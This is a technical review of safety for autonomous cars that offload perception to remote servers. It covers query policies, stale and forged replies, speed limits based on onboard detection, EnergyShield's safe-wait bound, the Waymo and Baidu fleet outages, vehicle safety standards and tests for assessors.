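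The small model also has to work with advice that is already out of date. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) trains for this by giving the fast part of its driving model information from the slow part after random delays. The fast part also receives every new camera frame and plans a path every 50 ms. In CARLA, average route completion was 94, compared with 37 for a version that repeated its previous command on every second step. But the fast part reads stored data from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter slow model, so splitting this design between a car and a server would take far more bandwidth than sending advice as text.

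### When to ask the large model

The simplest policy is to query the cloud at fixed intervals. *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared querying every three seconds with querying whenever an onboard model's urgency rating rose. The urgency-based system also queried every three seconds while a hazard lasted, and at least every ten seconds on a clear road.

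The remote model advised the onboard software but never controlled the car directly. The onboard software rejected advice if its confidence was below 0.6 or if it was more than two seconds old, or five seconds for a lane change. Before changing lanes, the software checked for 20 metres of free space ahead and 10 metres behind.

In 40 simulated runs, the car with no remote model failed all ten roadworks tests because it stopped and never changed lanes. Both policies with remote advice completed every run, and the selective one made 183 requests, compared with 399 for the other. A harder roadworks test followed, with 20 runs for each policy and network condition.

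| Added network problems | Requests, every 3 s | Requests, selective | Lane change, every 3 s (s) | Lane change, selective (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 105 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 500 ms delay | 196 | 102 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| 1 s delay, 10% loss | 192 | 113 | 7.5 | 11.2 |

The selective policy sent roughly half as many requests as the fixed-interval policy, but the car took two to four seconds longer to change lanes. Each policy completed 47 of 60 runs. Emergency braking occurred in 12 runs with the selective policy and 28 with the fixed-interval policy, but this doesn't show that sending requests selectively made the car safer, because the fixed-interval car had no onboard vision-language model to slow it down early. In nine of the selective policy's 13 failures, the car had largely steered around the roadworks but then drove too cautiously to pass them in time.

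Even when a scene looks urgent, querying a remote model doesn't help if the answer won't change what the car does. For example, a car that will stop for either a box or a bin doesn't need to know which one is ahead. The system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore queries the remote model only when it estimates that the answer would improve the car's path enough. To make this estimate, it generates several versions of the scene that fit what the car has detected and plans a path for each. In the CARLA simulator, this halved unnecessary requests compared with querying at fixed intervals, and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%.

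Both policies depend on the onboard model detecting that something is wrong. If it misses a pedestrian completely, the scene appears no more urgent, and there may be no alternative version for the planner to evaluate. The ten-second check by Ma and colleagues limits how long such a miss can go before it is checked, but a car at 60 mph travels 268 metres in that time.

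## Showing that offloading keeps the vehicle safe

The usual safety argument for offloading is that an onboard model still processes every frame, so a remote result can only help, and if the network fails, the car is no worse off than it would be without offloading. Schafhalter and colleagues make this argument for TURBO and call their approach "strictly better" than using onboard models alone.

The argument works well for average detection accuracy, which is what they measure, but it needs more premises to show safety. The remote result must be recent, genuine and better than the onboard result for that frame. Switching between models must not confuse the tracker or the planner, and the extra work must not slow the onboard model down. The car must also not drive faster, or in worse conditions, because it expects help. Even then, the argument shows only that offloading makes the car no more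 dangerous, so the onboard model still has to be safe enough to drive alone.

### When only the onboard model sees a pedestrian

Schafhalter and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy varies widely from frame to frame. The model with the better average can therefore still do worse on a particular frame. Suppose that out of 1,000 pedestrians, the onboard model detects 800, the remote model detects 900, and both detect 760. If the car uses the remote result whenever it arrives in time, it detects 100 more pedestrians overall but misses 40 that its own model had found. Compression could cause some of these misses, because the remote model may get a copy of the image in which a distant pedestrian has blurred into the background, while the onboard model works on the original.

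The car can avoid those 40 misses if remote results may add obstacles but never remove ones the onboard model has found. It then detects 940 of the 1,000, but it also has more false alarms because it reacts to the mistakes of both models. It should therefore slow gently for an obstacle that only the remote model reports, as it would for an unconfirmed report from a roadside unit, and brake hard once its own model confirms the obstacle.

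### Late, forged and misdirected results

Suppose a server stalls and returns a result 600 ms after the car captured the frame. If the software treats the result as current, a cyclist crossing the road at 5 m/s will appear three metres behind their true position, perhaps still at the kerb.

To avoid acting on an outdated result, the car can attach the capture time to each frame, have the server copy it into the reply, and compare it with the time the reply arrives. Both times come from the car's own clock, so the check doesn't need the synchronised clocks that roadside units do. The car can discard an old result or correct it for movement, as Carlak and colleagues do.

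An attacker who can forge replies could report a nonexistent pedestrian or leave out a real one. Encryption and certificates don't help if the attacker has taken over the server, as is also true of roadside units. Ordinary software errors can also produce wrong replies, for example if a busy server sends one car the result for another car's frame. The car can catch that error by sending a random number with each frame and rejecting any reply that doesn't return it.

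If remote results can't remove onboard detections, a forged reply can still slow the car down, but it can't make the car ignore a pedestrian its own model has found.

### Switching models while driving

Two models rarely place the bounding box for an object in exactly the same position. If the remote model places a standing pedestrian 0.4 metres closer to the road than the onboard model does, and the car switches from the onboard to the remote model between two frames 100 ms apart, the pedestrian appears to move towards the road at 4 m/s. A simple tracker may predict that the pedestrian is running into the car's path. Developers can reduce this problem by having the tracker treat the models as two separate sensors, each with its own typical error.

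Switching can also delay a correct reaction. Suppose only the remote model can detect a distant pedestrian, and the planner waits for five detections in a row before reacting. In TURBO's best five minutes on the road, 88% of requests returned a result. If losses were independent, five consecutive results would arrive only 53% of the time. If the planner instead required five detections out of seven, enough results would arrive 96% of the time.

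Offloading also uses onboard computing power, because the car has to compress images and manage the connection. In the Orin tests by Sharma and colleagues, a light extra load made the onboard model miss its deadline. If offloading has the same effect, the car is worse off than without offloading. Developers therefore need to reserve processing capacity for the onboard model and measure its running time with offloading switched on.

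### A speed limit based on the onboard model

The stopping condition used to set the deadline also gives the highest speed at which a car can stop for an obstacle it recognises at distance s:

v = a × (√(τ² + 2s/a) − τ)

With a total delay τ of half a second and braking a of 6 m/s², a car that recognises a stationary lorry at 80 metres can stop in time from 63 mph. If it recognises the lorry only at 62 metres, it can stop in time from at most 55 mph. Suppose the remote model recognises the lorry at 80 metres and the onboard model at 62, and the car drives at 63 mph because it relies on the remote model. If the connection drops just before the lorry comes into view, the car hits it at about 33 mph.

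If the car slows down only after the connection fails, it drives too fast for its own model for 1.8 seconds, the time it takes to go from 63 to 55 mph at a gentle 2 m/s². Keeping to 55 mph all the time is safer, and the remote model is still useful at that speed. If the car starts slowing gently half a second after the remote model recognises the lorry, and brakes fully half a second after its own model does, it stops with about six metres to spare instead of none.

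The same reasoning applies to weather. If an operator runs its cars in fog only because the remote model can handle fog, a network failure leaves all of them in conditions their onboard models can't handle.

### Calculating how long a car can wait

Formal methods go further than such rules by proving that, under stated assumptions, the car never enters an unsafe state. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) uses such a proof to calculate how long a car can safely wait for a remote answer. To save energy, it runs the onboard network only when waiting any longer might be unsafe, whereas TURBO runs it on every frame.

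The calculation starts from a safety function of the car's distance and heading:

h = (σ × cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ) / R − 1/r

Here r is the distance to the obstacle, and R is the radius of the zone around it that the car must not enter. The angle ξ is 0° when the car points directly away from the obstacle and 180° when it points straight at it. Engineers choose σ, a number between 0 and 1, to suit the car's steering. The car is safe as long as h is not negative. For example, if R is 4 metres and σ is 0.4, the car must stay at least 4 metres from the obstacle when pointing directly away from it, 4.5 metres when passing it side-on and 6.7 metres when heading straight for it.

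While the car waits, it holds its last steering and acceleration command. The longest safe wait, ν, is the solution of

√2 × L_h × ‖f‖ × ν × e^(L_f × ν) = h

‖f‖ measures how fast the car's distance, heading and speed are changing when the wait begins. L_h limits how much h can change as those quantities change, and L_f limits how quickly those rates can grow. The left side is therefore the most h can fall in ν seconds, so h can't drop below zero before then.

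Suppose this gives 110 ms. The system works in steps of 20 ms, so it rounds down to five steps, then subtracts one because its estimate of the car's state is one step old. That leaves 80 ms to wait for a reply. If the predicted reply time is longer than that, the system doesn't offload. If the reply doesn't arrive in time, the onboard network takes over. A separate program, the shield, corrects any steering command that would take the car into the forbidden zone.

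### What EnergyShield's proof covers

Odema and colleagues tested the system in CARLA on a 100-metre track with four pedestrians as obstacles, running each setting 35 times. Without the shield, the car avoided a collision in 66% of runs, and in only 23% when the pedestrians' positions varied more. With the shield, it avoided collisions in every run. All computing was onboard in these runs, so the improvement came from the shield rather than offloading.

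Offloading cut the neural networks' energy use by 24% when the car sent a new request as soon as it had a reply, and by 55% when it always waited the full safe time. It saved almost nothing within four metres of a pedestrian, where the safe wait was too short. With 50 ms queues at the server, the median saving with full waiting fell to 7%. In one comparison, the networks used 40 to 53 millijoules per pass with EnergyShield, or about 2 to 2.7 W at 50 passes a second. Offloading a network of this size would therefore hardly affect a car's range.

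The proof assumes a single stationary obstacle, a simplified model of steering, and a perception network that always outputs the exact distance and heading. In the tests, the simulator supplied these values directly. The proof therefore covers late answers but not missed pedestrians, which is a serious gap for a vehicle that offloads perception. The safety function requires the distance to a detected obstacle. Developers could subtract a margin from that distance to allow for measurement errors, but no margin helps with a pedestrian the car hasn't detected.

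The reaction-time budget of Sharma and colleagues (2026) and the server-capacity guarantee of Tajallifar and colleagues (2026) have the same limit. Both also deal with late results, but still depend on detecting the obstacle first.

### The San Francisco power cut

All these methods consider one car at a time, but a whole fleet can lose remote help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions where the traffic lights had gone out.

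Waymo's cars make their driving decisions entirely onboard, so this was not a failure of offloading. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and later began giving its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

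Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, so it isn't clear how much lost connections contributed.

Servers that run perception models can quickly build up a queue when requests arrive faster than they can process them, and a delay of 200 ms is already too long. A support team faces the same problem if it can answer ten requests a minute and a power cut raises demand to 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 20 minutes to reach the front.

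Stanford CIS points out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

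### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of cars being hit from behind.

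A lost connection is a plausible cause of the Wuhan stoppage, but this has not been officially confirmed. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days later, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were as a "minimum-risk" response. It also says one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that a customer service agent told another passenger there was a network fault. By September, when the service had partly restarted in outer districts, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

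If the column is right, the cars had a local fallback that only stopped them. Stopping may be acceptable for one car on a quiet street, but not for 100 cars on main roads. A car that offloads perception needs an onboard model good enough to get it at least to a safe place out of traffic.

### Failures that affect a whole fleet

Average reliability figures don't show the risk of many cars losing remote help at once. Suppose each of 100 cars loses its connection 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average one car is without help at any moment, and ten at once would be extremely rare. If all 100 instead depend on a single server that is down 1% of the time, each car is without help just as often, but the whole fleet loses it at the same time, for about 88 hours a year.

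Fleets share other weaknesses. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in a San Francisco traffic jam ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, the company recalled its robotaxis because they had trouble with closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. The remedy was a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

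Offloading makes all the cars in a fleet depend on the same server, remote model and mobile network. A faulty update to the remote model could affect every connected car within seconds, so an operator should test each update on a few cars first. The cars are also likely to lose their connections when they most need them, because a power cut can shut down traffic lights and base stations at the same time.

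### Safety standards for vehicles

Three international standards cover different causes of danger. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a detector that can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI, including training and test data.

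An offloading system needs ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 includes loss, delay, repetition and corruption among the communication faults that engineers should consider, but it applies to systems installed in the vehicle, so a carmaker can't assume that a mobile network or a rented server meets it. The practical answer is to treat everything beyond the car's antenna as unreliable and run the checks onboard. A remote result that arrives on time but omits a pedestrian falls mainly under ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 is also relevant if the cause is a gap in the training data.

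### United Nations and national rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer that relies on remote results would therefore have to explain what happens without them. The final edits changed the requirements for fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so assessors should use the June text rather than the April draft.

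A November 2026 draft guide to these rules says that a car driving in "real time" may combine its sensor data with contextual information such as maps. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list that also covers the UN rules, notes that the guide is not binding. Manufacturers shouldn't read the guide as permission to depend on remote perception, because a remote detection has to arrive within a fraction of a second, while a map can be stored in the car.

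China's rules are more specific about connections. Its first mandatory standard for highly automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The version submitted for approval in June required a car's onboard system to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance, according to 凤凰网. According to a summary on Webull, the issued standard requires cars to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver and sets out when they must carry out a minimum-risk strategy. The summary does not mention communications, so an assessor should check whether the issued standard still contains the June clause.

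Chinese authorities also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. In Shanghai, rules in force since 30 October require operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. Operators must also have one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three vehicles with special approval. Reaching 100 cars scattered across a city in 15 minutes would take almost 100 crews, so an operator that can meet the rule for one breakdown may fail to meet it in a stoppage like Wuhan's.

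### Tests and records for an assessor

An assessor should ask for evidence for each premise of the fallback argument. The tests below deliberately cause the failures, first in simulation and then, where safe, on a closed track.

| Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Cut the connection at top permitted speed, in fog and during a lane change | The car meets its deadlines and, if it can't continue, stops out of the traffic |
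| Delay, repeat and reorder replies | The car never treats an old result as current |
| Send forged replies and replies meant for another car | The car rejects them |
| Make the remote model report nothing, then phantom obstacles | The car still brakes for what its own model detects, and doesn't brake hard or swerve for phantoms |
| Switch between models every few frames | Steering and braking stay as smooth as with the onboard model alone |
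| Compress and upload images at full load | Even the slowest onboard results meet the deadline |
| Disconnect every car in a district at once | The cars clear the junctions, and support staff and recovery crews keep up |

For each remote result, the car should record when it captured the frame, when the reply arrived, which model version produced it, what both models detected and which detections the planner used. It should also log its speed and the maximum speed allowed without remote help. With these records, an assessor can find every case where the remote model missed something the onboard model detected, and check how the car responded.

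To show with 95% confidence that remote results cause a dangerous decision in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with road users, an operator needs about 30,000 independent encounters without such a decision. A car can process 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so the operator has to count separate encounters instead of frames.

The operator should also supply fleet-wide records of every time several cars lost their connection at once, including the number of cars affected, where they stopped, the longest wait for remote help and the time it took to clear the road.
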